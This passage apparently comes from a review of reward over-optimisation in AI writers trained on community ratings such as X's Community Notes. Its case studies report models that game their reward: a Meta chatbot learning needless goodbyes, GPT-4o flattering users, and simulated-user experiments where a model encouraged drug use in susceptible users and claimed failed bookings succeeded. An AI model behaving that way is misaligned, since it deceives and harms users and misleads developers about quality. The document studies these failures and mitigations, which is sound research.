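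That evidence creates a further problem if it is noisy. If a developer compares the panel with one fact-checker who is sometimes too harsh, every rater will look too generous by the same amount on those occasions, so the fact-checker's noise will look like an error the raters share. Two checks with independent mistakes can distinguish noise from shared error, but independence is hard to establish. The correlation between the two outside AI judges that Afrin and Shihab compared was 0.42 on a set of maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the judges tended to rank the answers in opposite orders.

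The overstatement caused by selection also has an upper bound. If the averaged error has a variance of $v$ and no heavier tail than a normal distribution, choosing the best of $n$ drafts overstates the winner's quality by at most $\sqrt{2v\log n}$ on average, apart from any constant offset. For unlimited raters in the earlier example, $v$ is 0.5 and the bound for 100 drafts is 2.15, about twice the actual overstatement of 1.02. Going from 100 drafts to 10,000 raises the bound by 41%. The bound assumes that the errors behave the same way throughout the search, which can fail when a policy trains against the panel and moves to unfamiliar answers.

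### How training amplifies a small tilt

A reward can also go wrong without any error in fitting it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and answers that either agree with the belief or correct it. Let $A$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that corrects. Under the idealised policy from KL-penalised training, with $\beta$ once more as the strength of the penalty, the rate of agreement changes by

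$$\Pr_{\pi}(A=1) - \Pr_{\pi_{\text{base}}}(A=1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

Agreement therefore increases whenever agreeing answers are over-represented among the starting model's highly rewarded answers.

For example, suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 62% of the time. A perfectly fitted Bradley–Terry reward then scores agreement about half a point higher. If the starting model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, training with $\beta = 1$ raises that to 41%, and training with $\beta = 0.1$ raises it to 98%. With the smaller $\beta$, the policy turns the raters' modest preference into near-certain agreement, even though the reward model predicts their choices exactly.

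Shapira and colleagues also show that, when the Bradley–Terry model describes the population's preferences, agreement has a higher average reward than correction exactly when the average log-odds of choosing an agreeing answer over a correcting one are positive. This average depends on how strong each preference is, as well as on how often agreement wins. For example, raters might prefer a typical agreeing answer to nine corrections in ten by 55% to 45%, but choose the tenth correction, an excellent one, 95% of the time. Corrections would then have the higher average reward, because the one strong loss outweighs the nine mild wins.

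This comparison of averages determines the direction only when optimisation is weak. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can reverse the result.

To see how common the problem is, the researchers used factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first one. For each question, they told a model to write 64 answers agreeing with the user and 64 correcting the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on about 30–40% of prompts. Best-of-n then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest, as the theory predicts. Because the model was explicitly told to agree or correct, the 30–40% figure may not match ordinary use.

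The covariance formula holds for any feature of an answer and any reward, including a bridging score. If both camps slightly prefer notes that sound certain, training could amplify that preference until the policy sounds certain even where the evidence is weak.

Agreement with the user may be less of a problem for community notes. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the tilt toward agreement is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because people then reward support for their own mistakes. Community Notes raters mostly judge notes on other people's posts, though they can still prefer a note that matches a misconception they hold.

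### The noisiest group can set the score

Noisy estimates can lead a worst-off rule to favour a group that needs no help. They also make it overrate the drafts it selects.

Suppose the left would rate each of 100 drafts at 0.7, and the right would rate each at 0.5. The drafts are equally good, so selection cannot improve the result. The predictor is exact for the left, but its predictions for the right have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Under the worst-off rule, almost every draft's score is the prediction for the right, so the system selects a draft for which that prediction is much too high. That draft scores about 0.70, although the right would rate it at 0.5. Averaging the two groups' predictions instead halves the effect of the error, so the selected draft's score is only about 0.13 too high.

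The rule also gives some protection. In the example, the exact prediction for the left caps the score at 0.7, and an exploit that inflates one group's prediction cannot raise the score above any other group's prediction. Whether this protection outweighs the noise depends on how unequal the groups' data are. Afrin and Shihab compared a similar rule, the minimum over five AI judges, with the judges' average when choosing among 32 answers to each maths problem. The two rules selected answers of statistically indistinguishable quality, and the minimum inflated the selected answers' scores more. However, the model that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, and the judges did not represent groups with different values.

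A bridging score has a milder version of this weakness. In a jury with 90 members on the left and 10 on the right, all equally far from the centre, the intercept gives each side half the weight, so each right-wing juror counts nine times as much as a left-wing one. If the jurors' errors are independent and of the same size, the intercept's error variance is about 2.8 times that of the plain average. A jury with equal numbers from each side would avoid this extra noise, if the predictor has enough real ratings from both.

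### Simulated raters with one model behind them

Simulating more jurors adds little when one network predicts all their ratings, as in Supernotes. If the jurors' prediction errors had a correlation of 0.9, a jury of 100 would give about as much information as 1.1 independent raters.

Using several different models may not solve the problem. In one test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four AI judges was worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure could be higher, because they measured errors against another AI judge, whose own noise would look like error shared by the panel.

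Shared prediction errors are a particular problem for a bridging reward, which treats agreement between camps as a sign of quality. Agreement between real left-wing and right-wing raters is informative partly because the two groups tend to miss different things. In a simulated jury, one model predicts the ratings of both sides, so a draft that exploits a flaw in that model can raise predicted approval on both sides at once and look like an ideal bridging note.

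## Observed cases of over-optimising community feedback

The clearest cases are chatbots that companies trained on pooled user reactions. There is less evidence on cross-group ratings, because no published training run has used a bridging score as its reward. But Community Notes already gives people who run AI note writers a strong incentive to win approval from both sides, and this incentive has had some visible effects.

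### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do this for about one answer in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* describes how Meta's researchers used these hearts to train a reward model. They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. The reward model learned from a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, an answer and a label showing whether the user had left a heart.

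The reward model predicted users' behaviour well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. However, it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals.

The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For all three, they weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and varied only the weight on predicted hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

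| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in real hearts | Answers containing "bye" | Helpfulness score | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 | 11.4% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 | 12.8% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 | 12.7% |

The smaller gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. The larger gain is well established, but it is only a rise from 1 heart per thousand answers to about 1.3.

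The researchers found the problem by reading conversations. The version with the highest weight ended chats for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, probably because people leave hearts at the end of a conversation they have enjoyed. The policy learned to say goodbye even when the user had not enjoyed the conversation. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

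This failure differs from the one that Gao and colleagues measured in 2022, where the source of the labels gave lower scores as training continued. Here, real hearts were still rising at the highest weight, so the reward model still reflected what users clicked. But the clicks had become a worse guide to quality, and collecting more of them would not have revealed the problem. It showed up in the separate helpfulness score, which fell by 16% even though the researchers were also training the model to raise it.

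### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, a few days after releasing it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thinks the ratings probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

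The exact role of the thumbs data is uncertain because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the thumbs reward removed. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. This explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' result that training can greatly amplify a modest preference for agreement, but the incident doesn't prove it.

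When OpenAI checked the update before release, the offline tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences, so the trial relied on much the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If users like flattery, both the trial and the reward will favour a flattering model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' approval.

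OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday and by Sunday had concluded from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. The feedback was purely pooled and came from people rating answers to their own questions.

### A small group of susceptible users

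*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that pooling feedback doesn't protect against manipulation when the model can tell users apart. An answer that pleases 2% of users and repels the rest should score badly if everyone sees it, but a model that can identify the 2% can give that answer only to them.

The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round, they trained the model on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations. In one setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about habits such as drug use. In another, they asked it to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the users could not see the error. Other settings involved political questions and advice on risky choices.

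When all the simulated users gave feedback that the model could exploit, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users' drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views and claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. Similar behaviour emerged in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users susceptible and included in the conversation hints about each user's character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

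Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible to a harmful habit, and that encouraging it raises the chance of a thumbs-up by 50 percentage points among them and lowers it by 50 points among everyone else. Encouraging all users would lower the model's average approval by 48 points, but encouraging only the susceptible ones would raise it by one point. That gain is small, but approval among other users doesn't fall, so optimising for approval would not discourage the behaviour.

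The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, even though its behaviour had changed. The researchers could see the harm because they knew which users were susceptible and examined their conversations separately. When they used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of making them.

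These users were simulated, and real people may be harder to exploit. Williams and colleagues also point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its answer, so it can't adapt to that person's weaknesses. A model writing a public note can't adapt to individual raters either, because they all see the same text. The booking failure is more relevant to notes, because a rater who never opens a note's link knows as little about whether the source supports the note as those users knew about their bookings.

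### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by pooling people's votes between pairs of answers, and companies can optimise for those votes by testing many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies could test unreleased versions privately and withdraw scores they did not want published. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4 in April 2025. At the launch, it advertised the Arena score of an experimental chat version that differed from the model it released.

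The paper also estimated that even a limited amount of extra Arena data could improve a model's relative performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test set drawn from the same kind of prompts. This is good evidence that companies can train for Arena, but it is little evidence of better performance elsewhere, because ArenaHard resembles the training data.

The researchers discovered the private testing by accident. According to a passage from the paper quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, they had submitted a model of their own and noticed that Arena showed it to voters less often than companies' proprietary models. They asked the organisers why, and in the discussions that followed they learned that some companies were testing several versions in private.

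Luck is one reason that choosing the best of 27 versions can raise a score. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. LMArena's organisers replied that this bias shrinks towards zero as more people vote on the chosen model. The Decoder reported that they also called the simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* unrealistic because it treated the versions as equally capable. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, they said they planned improvements.

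Second, voters may really prefer one version. More votes will not remove that advantage, and the organisers consider finding the best version part of a benchmark's purpose. This is reasonable if voters prefer the version because it is more useful. If they prefer it for its length or confident tone, the company has optimised for a weakness in the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* concludes that private testing and unequal access to data encourage this kind of overfitting. The number of private versions alone isn't enough to show overfitting, since developers would also test many versions to make a better model.

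### Persuasive but inaccurate notes

Li and colleagues predicted that AI writers might produce persuasive but inaccurate Community Notes, make notes bland and uniform, and overload the raters. Inaccurate notes can be persuasive only if raters from both camps sometimes approve notes they should reject.

Raters approve some poorly supported notes, according to *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025). The study examined 634 human-written health notes with Helpful status and 634 that raters had judged Not Helpful. GPT-4.1 checked whether each note's sources were relevant to the post and, if so, whether the note represented them accurately. Among the Helpful notes, 89.3% passed the first check and 75.2% passed both, compared with 71.5% and 44.3% of the Not Helpful notes.

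A note can correctly reject a claim and still fail the check because its source doesn't support it. For example, one post claimed that the American Heart Association had warned of irreversible heart damage in 90% of vaccinated people. The Helpful note under it cited a page from the association about heart disease that did not mention COVID-19 vaccines. This may be why the results look worse than those of Allen and colleagues (2024), who, as Miller and colleagues report, found that 97% of the COVID-19 vaccine notes they studied were entirely accurate.

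In the 2026 version of their paper, Wu and colleagues say that raters often confuse fluent writing with factual accuracy. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't measure fluency or compare polished and clumsy versions of the same claim. Raters might instead not have opened the links, or might already have known that the post was wrong. Two experts reviewed the 89 Helpful notes that had relevant sources but failed the accuracy check, and found unsupported claims, misread sources and sweeping generalisations. Their review doesn't show why raters missed these problems.

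Raters' verdicts are still informative. In this sample, 63% of the notes that passed both checks had Helpful status, compared with 31% of those that failed. But the sample was balanced by design and left out notes without a verdict, so these percentages do not apply to Community Notes as a whole.

Nobody had optimised these notes with a reward model, so the study shows only that a trained writer could exploit this weakness. AI writing does not necessarily make the problem worse. When OpenAI's o3 model found its own sources and wrote notes for the posts that had Helpful human notes, 94.2% of its notes passed both checks. However, GPT-4.1 may be more lenient towards text from another language model, and o3 had not been trained to please Community Notes raters. A writer trained on their ratings could behave differently.

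### Accurate notes that raters do not publish

Li and colleagues do not list the opposite failure, in which an accurate note earns no reward because one side resents it. During the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral race, influencers claimed that changing vote totals on the Associated Press website showed that the count was rigged against the candidate Spencer Pratt. The Associated Press, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed this. People and AI writers proposed notes, but none reached Helpful status.

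An analysis of 1.9 million notes from 13 countries, published in *Science Advances* in July 2026, found that Community Notes systematically struggled to publish corrections on polarising subjects, including elections. It attributed this to the algorithm's design. The problem can therefore arise without AI writers, but rewarding writers for notes rated Helpful can worsen it by changing which posts they choose to annotate.

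One AI writer was built in 2026 to correct rumours about American elections, and its operator approves every note before submission. X restricts writers with too few successful notes, so the operator expanded into health to improve the writer's record. Notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, did well. Notes saying that COVID-19 vaccines are safe or that ivermectin does not cure cancer got a very negative response.

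This is the closest thing to an observed case of over-optimising a cross-group signal. The writer's share of Helpful notes can rise if it covers easier subjects, while the election rumours it was built to correct go uncorrected. A person made that change, not a training algorithm, but the same reward would also favour it in training. The only evidence is one operator's experience, and that operator also judged which notes were accurate.

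### Uniform notes and overloaded raters

Li and colleagues feared that AI writers would converge on a single inoffensive style. The classifier and filters that screen the Community Writer's drafts could push them toward that style. Raters also often reject notes that add background instead of answering the specific claim. In Li and Bakker's trial, raters called AI notes argumentative or biased less often than human notes, possibly because the AI notes were blander or just better written.

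None of this shows that notes have become more alike. Researchers could test this by comparing notes on similar posts from before and after September 2025, when X began allowing AI writers. Similar wording might not matter much in a short correction, but it would be more worrying if most notes relied on the same few sources or overlooked the same kinds of claim.

Ratings were already scarce before AI writers arrived. Wu and colleagues collected 30,791 health notes written up to August 2025, and 87.9% of them never received a verdict. Miller and colleagues report that in June 2026, 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, roughly the minimum for Helpful status. The other 46% had at least ten, so a shortage of ratings can't fully explain why they had no verdict.

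Despite the overload, the number of notes reaching Helpful status each day rose by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. The Community Writer also used ratings more efficiently than X's top writers, with 29% of the ratings on its notes going to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% for theirs. But Miller and colleagues do not report whether human-written notes now get fewer ratings than before, which would suggest crowding out. Everyone could benefit if raters rate more notes in total, but good human-written notes could fail for lack of attention if raters divide the same effort among more notes.

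### The Community Writer's incentives

The Community Writer is the system most strongly optimised for rater approval, because Helpful status affects how X trains it, which drafts it submits and how many notes it may publish. If raters from both camps approve a note that misstates its source, the note can count as a success at each of these stages, so the system might repeat the mistake more often.

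X's evaluation of the system would not catch inaccurate notes that raters liked, because Miller and colleagues' definition of low quality excludes them. The filter that compares sources with a post's images or video should catch some errors, but it is part of the system and not an independent check of the notes that X publishes.

Miller and colleagues do not report an accuracy audit of the Community Writer's notes or cite an independent one. The vaccine study they cite predates AI writers on Community Notes. The outside analyses by Li and Bakker and by R Street Institute also relied on ratings and note status. The Community Writer's success with raters is not enough to establish that it is very accurate, though it may be.

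### Documented and inferred failures

| Failure | Pooled feedback | Cross-group ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The model exploits a superficial feature | Documented in a live chatbot that kept saying goodbye | Inferred |
| The model flatters users | Documented in GPT-4o, though the thumbs reward's exact role is uncertain | Inferred |
| The model treats susceptible users differently | Documented with simulated users | Unlikely for a public note that everyone sees |
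| Raters approve claims that the sources do not support | The hearts reward model was poor at judging facts | Documented in human-written notes; the effect of training on ratings is unknown |
| Writers move to less contested subjects | No case found | Reported by the operator of one AI writer |
| Notes become more uniform | Training on hearts made a chatbot's tone more cheerful | Not measured |
| Ratings are too scarce | A heart for about one answer in a thousand | Documented before AI writers joined; their effect is unknown |

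A failure seen with pooled feedback is likely to recur with cross-group ratings if both camps share the tendency that caused it. People on the left and right probably both leave hearts at the end of pleasant conversations, so a bridging score would also have rewarded the needless goodbyes. Political flattery is less likely to be rewarded, because an answer that praises one camp's views would usually lose support from the other. But much of GPT-4o's flattery concerned users' own feelings and plans, and requiring agreement between camps would not remove such praise if raters in both enjoy it.

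Avoiding contested subjects is more specific to cross-group rewards, because a note that one group hates may get no reward, no matter how large a majority likes it.

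## Methods that limit over-optimisation and what they cost

A reward built from community ratings can fail because the reward model mispredicts the ratings or because the raters misjudge the notes. Most published methods address the first problem, either by limiting how far the policy can exploit a bad prediction or by improving the predictions. Neither approach helps when raters on all sides approve a false note.

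### Optimising less

A developer can strengthen the KL penalty, stop training early or choose among fewer drafts. These limits give the policy less opportunity to exploit errors in the reward, but they do not correct those errors.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters, and flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement. When they trained a policy against a single reward model, eliminating over-optimisation took a KL penalty of 0.2, which significantly lowered the final gold reward.

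The penalty discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. It penalises a note writer for moving away from the starting model, whether the note writer has learned to check when a video was filmed or to sound certain. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers want the policy to move away wherever they can be confident of an improvement.

Choosing the right limit requires a gold measure, because the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has peaked. It also requires trying several limits. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each penalty strength, and in RLCF real people would have to rate notes from each policy.

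Where quality rises and then falls, stopping too early loses fairly little quality. On the best-of-n curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, stopping at half the distance to the peak keeps three-quarters of the peak gain. In the earlier example with a peak at about 1,400 samples, 12 samples would reach that point. But where quality would have kept rising, the limit only does harm. In the simple model of drafts with a shared error, cutting the number of drafts from 100 to 10 makes the winning note's score less inflated but the note itself worse, because its shared error and true value both fall by 39%.

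Limits are harder to set when operators improve a writer by editing its prompt. Wahi notes that one new line can substantially change a model's answers, so capping the size of an edit does not limit its effect. Operators can at least read the prompt, compare versions and restore an old one.

### Several reward models instead of one

An ensemble is a set of reward models that all score the same answer. If the models make different mistakes, combining their scores makes it harder for the policy to exploit any one model's mistakes.

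Coste and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models, trained on identical data with different random seeds. They compared three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$R(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(r_j(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2$$

where $r_j$ is the score from model $j$, $\bar r$ is the mean of the $k$ scores and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The last two are forms of conservative scoring, which gives a doubtful answer a low score.

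Suppose four models score a draft at 0.4 and a fifth, which has a flaw, scores it at 1.6. The mean is 0.64, so this draft beats one that all five models score at 0.6. Its lowest score is 0.4 and its penalised score, with $\lambda = 0.5$, is 0.52, so it loses under either conservative rule. But a poor draft that all five models score at 0.9 beats both under all three rules.

In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, ensembles achieved a final gold reward up to about 30% higher than a single reward model did when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. The gold reward never fell with the two conservative rules, but it did fall with averaging the ensemble's scores when labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty of 0.01. This penalty was a twentieth of what the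 single reward model needed and had no notable drawback.

This design suits ensembles. The gold model supplied the labels, so they agreed with its scores apart from random noise, and the main remaining errors were the kind that averaging removes.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences, which can contain systematic mistakes. They pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. These 25 models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering as a helpful assistant.

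These differences make an ensemble useful. On the Reddit task, the researchers used a larger reward model to compare the best-of-n summaries with the starting model's. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for an ensemble whose members did not.

The researchers then looked for faults that the ensembles had failed to prevent and found five. About 8% of the assistant's training answers used a list format, but after reinforcement learning against an ensemble, roughly 50% of its answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long, as did the passages they copied from the posts. In a third task, which rewarded summaries for agreeing with their source, the summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A note writer rewarded only for accuracy might do the same, because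 a note with fewer claims is less likely to contain an error.

Every member of an ensemble had learned to associate these features with quality. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, so their agreement there does not indicate safety. When PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen the preference data, acted as the judge, it detected more over-optimisation than the larger reward model, which had learned from the same data as the ensembles. A gold measure built from the training ratings can therefore miss the ensembles' faults.

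Later work has mostly reduced the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used one network with three scoring layers on top and reported less over-optimisation than with a standard reward model. But the layers share the rest of the network, so they probably share many of its errors.

*PIRA* (Xue, 2025) uses a single reward model to score each answer under six differently worded instructions, then averages the scores. It also averages over 12 random variations of the scoring layer. Without these changes, the gold reward rose and then fell during training, but with them it kept rising throughout the run. The variations added about 7% to the running time, while using six instructions takes six times the computation. Most of the gain in accuracy came from adding an instruction at all (from 64.3% to 73.0% on one dataset), and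 averaging raised it only to 75.5%. The gold and proxy models came from the same family, so the experiment provides little evidence about errors they share.

In 2026, Afrin and Shihab found a small benefit from averaging several judges. When judges chose among 32 answers to each maths problem, averaging five judges led to a correct choice 2.8 percentage points more often than using a single judge. More elaborate ways of weighting the five judges did not do detectably better than the plain average. The five judges together still chose correctly on only 10% of problems, although about 37% had a correct answer among the candidates.

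In RLCF, a developer could train several rating predictors on different language models. The penalty for disagreement should compare the predictors' outputs for the same rater. If it compared predictions for raters from different political camps, it would penalise a note for being contested, which the bridging score already does. Cautious scoring of this kind also favours drafts that resemble notes people have already rated, which could make notes blander or make the policy less likely to cover new subjects.

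### Accuracy as a condition

Catching a mistake that raters share requires evidence from outside their ratings. The obvious first check is whether a note's sources support it. About a quarter of the Helpful health notes that Wu and colleagues examined failed such a check. The filters in Supernotes and the Community Writer cover only parts of the problem, such as broken links and mismatched images. Li and colleagues suggest training models to verify sources as they write.

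The developer must then decide how to include accuracy in the reward. If the developer adds it to approval, a note's high approval can offset its low accuracy. In this invented example, both scores run from 0 to 1.

| Draft | Accuracy | Approval | Average of the two | Approval, if accuracy is at least 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Plain | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
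| Polished but overstated | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 | Rejected |

The overstated draft has the higher average score. If accuracy had 70% of the weight, the careful draft would lead by 0.83 to 0.75, but a draft that scored 0.85 on both accuracy and approval would still beat the careful one. Whatever the weights, training can raise the weighted average by giving up some accuracy for enough approval.

A threshold stops that trade below the required level. If $a$ is accuracy, $b$ is approval and $\tau$ is the minimum accuracy, the reward is

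$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} b(x,y) & \text{if } a(x,y) \ge \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the plain draft scores higher even though the careful one is more accurate, because accuracy above 0.9 does not increase the reward. The rule also gives the same reward to a draft that just misses the threshold and to a complete fabrication, so a policy that often misses it gets little guidance on how to improve.

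The threshold is only as reliable as the check used to enforce it. Suppose an automated checker wrongly passes 10% of inaccurate drafts, and its mistakes on different drafts are independent. A writer who makes ten attempts at the same false claim then has a 65% chance of getting at least one past the checker. Reinforcement learning makes far more than ten attempts, so the policy can over-optimise the checker as it would any other reward.

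Expert audits are harder to exploit if developers keep the results out of training, but they are slow. By a standard calculation, detecting a fall in accuracy from 95% to 90% with 80% probability takes about 430 notes from each version of the model. If two fact-checkers each spent 15 minutes on every note, checking one version would take 215 hours of their combined time. A formal guarantee would need much more data. Afrin and Shihab derived a limit on how much selection can exploit a panel's errors, but with 80 pairs of maths answers the limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would take around 100,000 pairs.

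Giving expert auditors a veto over individual notes would also weaken the case for Community Notes, which is that people who distrust professional fact-checkers may trust a divided community. As a compromise, experts could judge samples of notes and decide whether a version of the model is fit to use, while raters continue to decide which notes appear.

### Fresh ratings and held-out raters

Li and colleagues propose that people rate every note before it appears, which should keep drafts that score well with the reward model but don't convince the raters from reaching readers. The raters will still approve a false note if it persuades them, and they will spend time on every bad draft they reject.

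Retraining the reward model on ratings of the policy's latest notes can correct its predictions for unfamiliar writing. For example, if the policy has started adding five links to every note and raters dislike this, they will rate those notes lower. The rated notes should include a random sample of drafts, even those with low predicted scores. If only drafts with high predicted scores are rated, retraining can't correct the scores of good notes that the reward model wrongly rejected. Coste and colleagues fitted their reward models only once, so they leave open whether ensembles would help as much with regular retraining.

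Holding back some ratings shows whether the policy has improved for people in general or only for those whose ratings trained it. Eisenstein and colleagues describe how Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate parts of their preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to measure it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this gap may understate the problem because both models shared the same pretraining data.

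A stricter test is to exclude some raters from training and use their ratings to check whether the gains carry over to them. A developer can exclude a random fifth of raters in each political camp to test this on people similar to the training raters. Excluding an entire group, such as raters from one country, tests it on people who differ from them. Suppose predicted approval rises by 0.10 during training. If actual approval rises by 0.09 among the random fifth but by 0.02 in the excluded country, the policy has mostly learned the tastes of the countries it trained on.

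Holding out some ratings leaves less data for training, but volunteers do no extra work because those ratings can still count towards a note's publication. The method works only if the reward model learns from individual ratings rather than from a note's final status, because the held-out raters helped to decide that status.

Fresh ratings are scarce, and many notes already fail to get the roughly ten ratings that Helpful status requires. Collecting ten ratings for each of 2,000 drafts takes 20,000 ratings. Ten such rounds of retraining would take 200,000, nearly twice as many as all the AI and human notes in Li and Bakker's trial received. Random sampling adds to the burden on raters because many of the drafts will be weak. Miller and colleagues suggest that volunteers find it satisfying when a note they rated becomes visible, so having to rate many poor drafts might drive some of them away.

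One way to try to learn more from each rating is to collect ratings on drafts where the reward models in an ensemble disagree. Afrin and Shihab report that Gleave and Irving (2022) found this worked no better for language reward models than choosing examples at random.

Li and colleagues suggest reducing the number of ratings needed instead. When a false claim reappears, a system could adapt a note that raters have already approved, and people could vote on whether it fits the new post. Software could also group near-identical drafts so that raters see only a few distinct ones. However, a badly matched reused note would seem to have the community's approval in a context that nobody had judged.

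### Critics and debates

Raters could also make better use of their time. Li and colleagues propose that one AI argue against a note by checking its sources and searching for counter-evidence, while another defends it. The rater would then judge the argument instead of researching the claim from scratch.

They report no trial of this with Community Notes raters, and the related research they cite is mixed. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helps people supervise unreliable experts. But Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) found that language models are more persuasive than people with an incentive to persuade, and a persuasive critic can talk raters out of approving a true note.

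A trial would therefore have to count both the inaccurate notes that raters approve and the accurate ones they don't. Suppose 20 of 100 notes are inaccurate, and raters without help approve 8 of those and 56 of the 80 accurate ones. With a critic, they approve 4 inaccurate notes and 40 accurate ones. The share of approved notes that are inaccurate falls from 12.5% to 9.1%, but readers lose 16 accurate notes. If reading the debate also doubled the time per rating, the same volunteers would rate half as many notes in the same time.

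Bridging adds the risk that, if everyone reads the same AI critique first, raters on the left and right will share its errors. Showing the critique to a random half of raters would limit this risk and let researchers measure how much the critique changes raters' judgement.

### An evaluation during training

A developer could look for over-optimisation by saving the policy at several points in training and having each saved version write notes on the same posts. The developer would then plot the predicted bridging score, ratings from held-out raters in each group, and audited accuracy against KL divergence from the starting model. The numbers below are invented.

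| KL divergence | Predicted bridging score | Held-out rating, left | Held-out rating, right | Audited accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 94% |
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 90% |
| 36 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 84% |

Up to a KL divergence of 4, every measure improves. Between 4 and 16, both groups like the notes more but accuracy falls, which suggests that the policy is exploiting a weakness the groups share. More ratings would not reveal this problem, so the remedy is a stricter accuracy check or an earlier stop. Between 16 and 36, the predicted score rises while right-leaning raters' actual ratings drop sharply. The reward model now overestimates how much this group likes the notes, and fresh ratings from the group could correct it.

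To spot either form of over-optimisation, a developer should follow Wahi's advice and report the proxy and independently judged quality separately, not just the gap between them. The gap can widen while quality is still improving if the predicted score rises faster than the ratings.

The posts should include contested subjects, and the developer should record how often each version declines to write a note. Otherwise a policy could raise its accuracy and ratings by avoiding posts about elections and vaccines. Each rater should see only one version's note on a given post, and the auditors should not know which version wrote it. With 430 posts, four versions and ten ratings per note, the evaluation would use 17,200 ratings.

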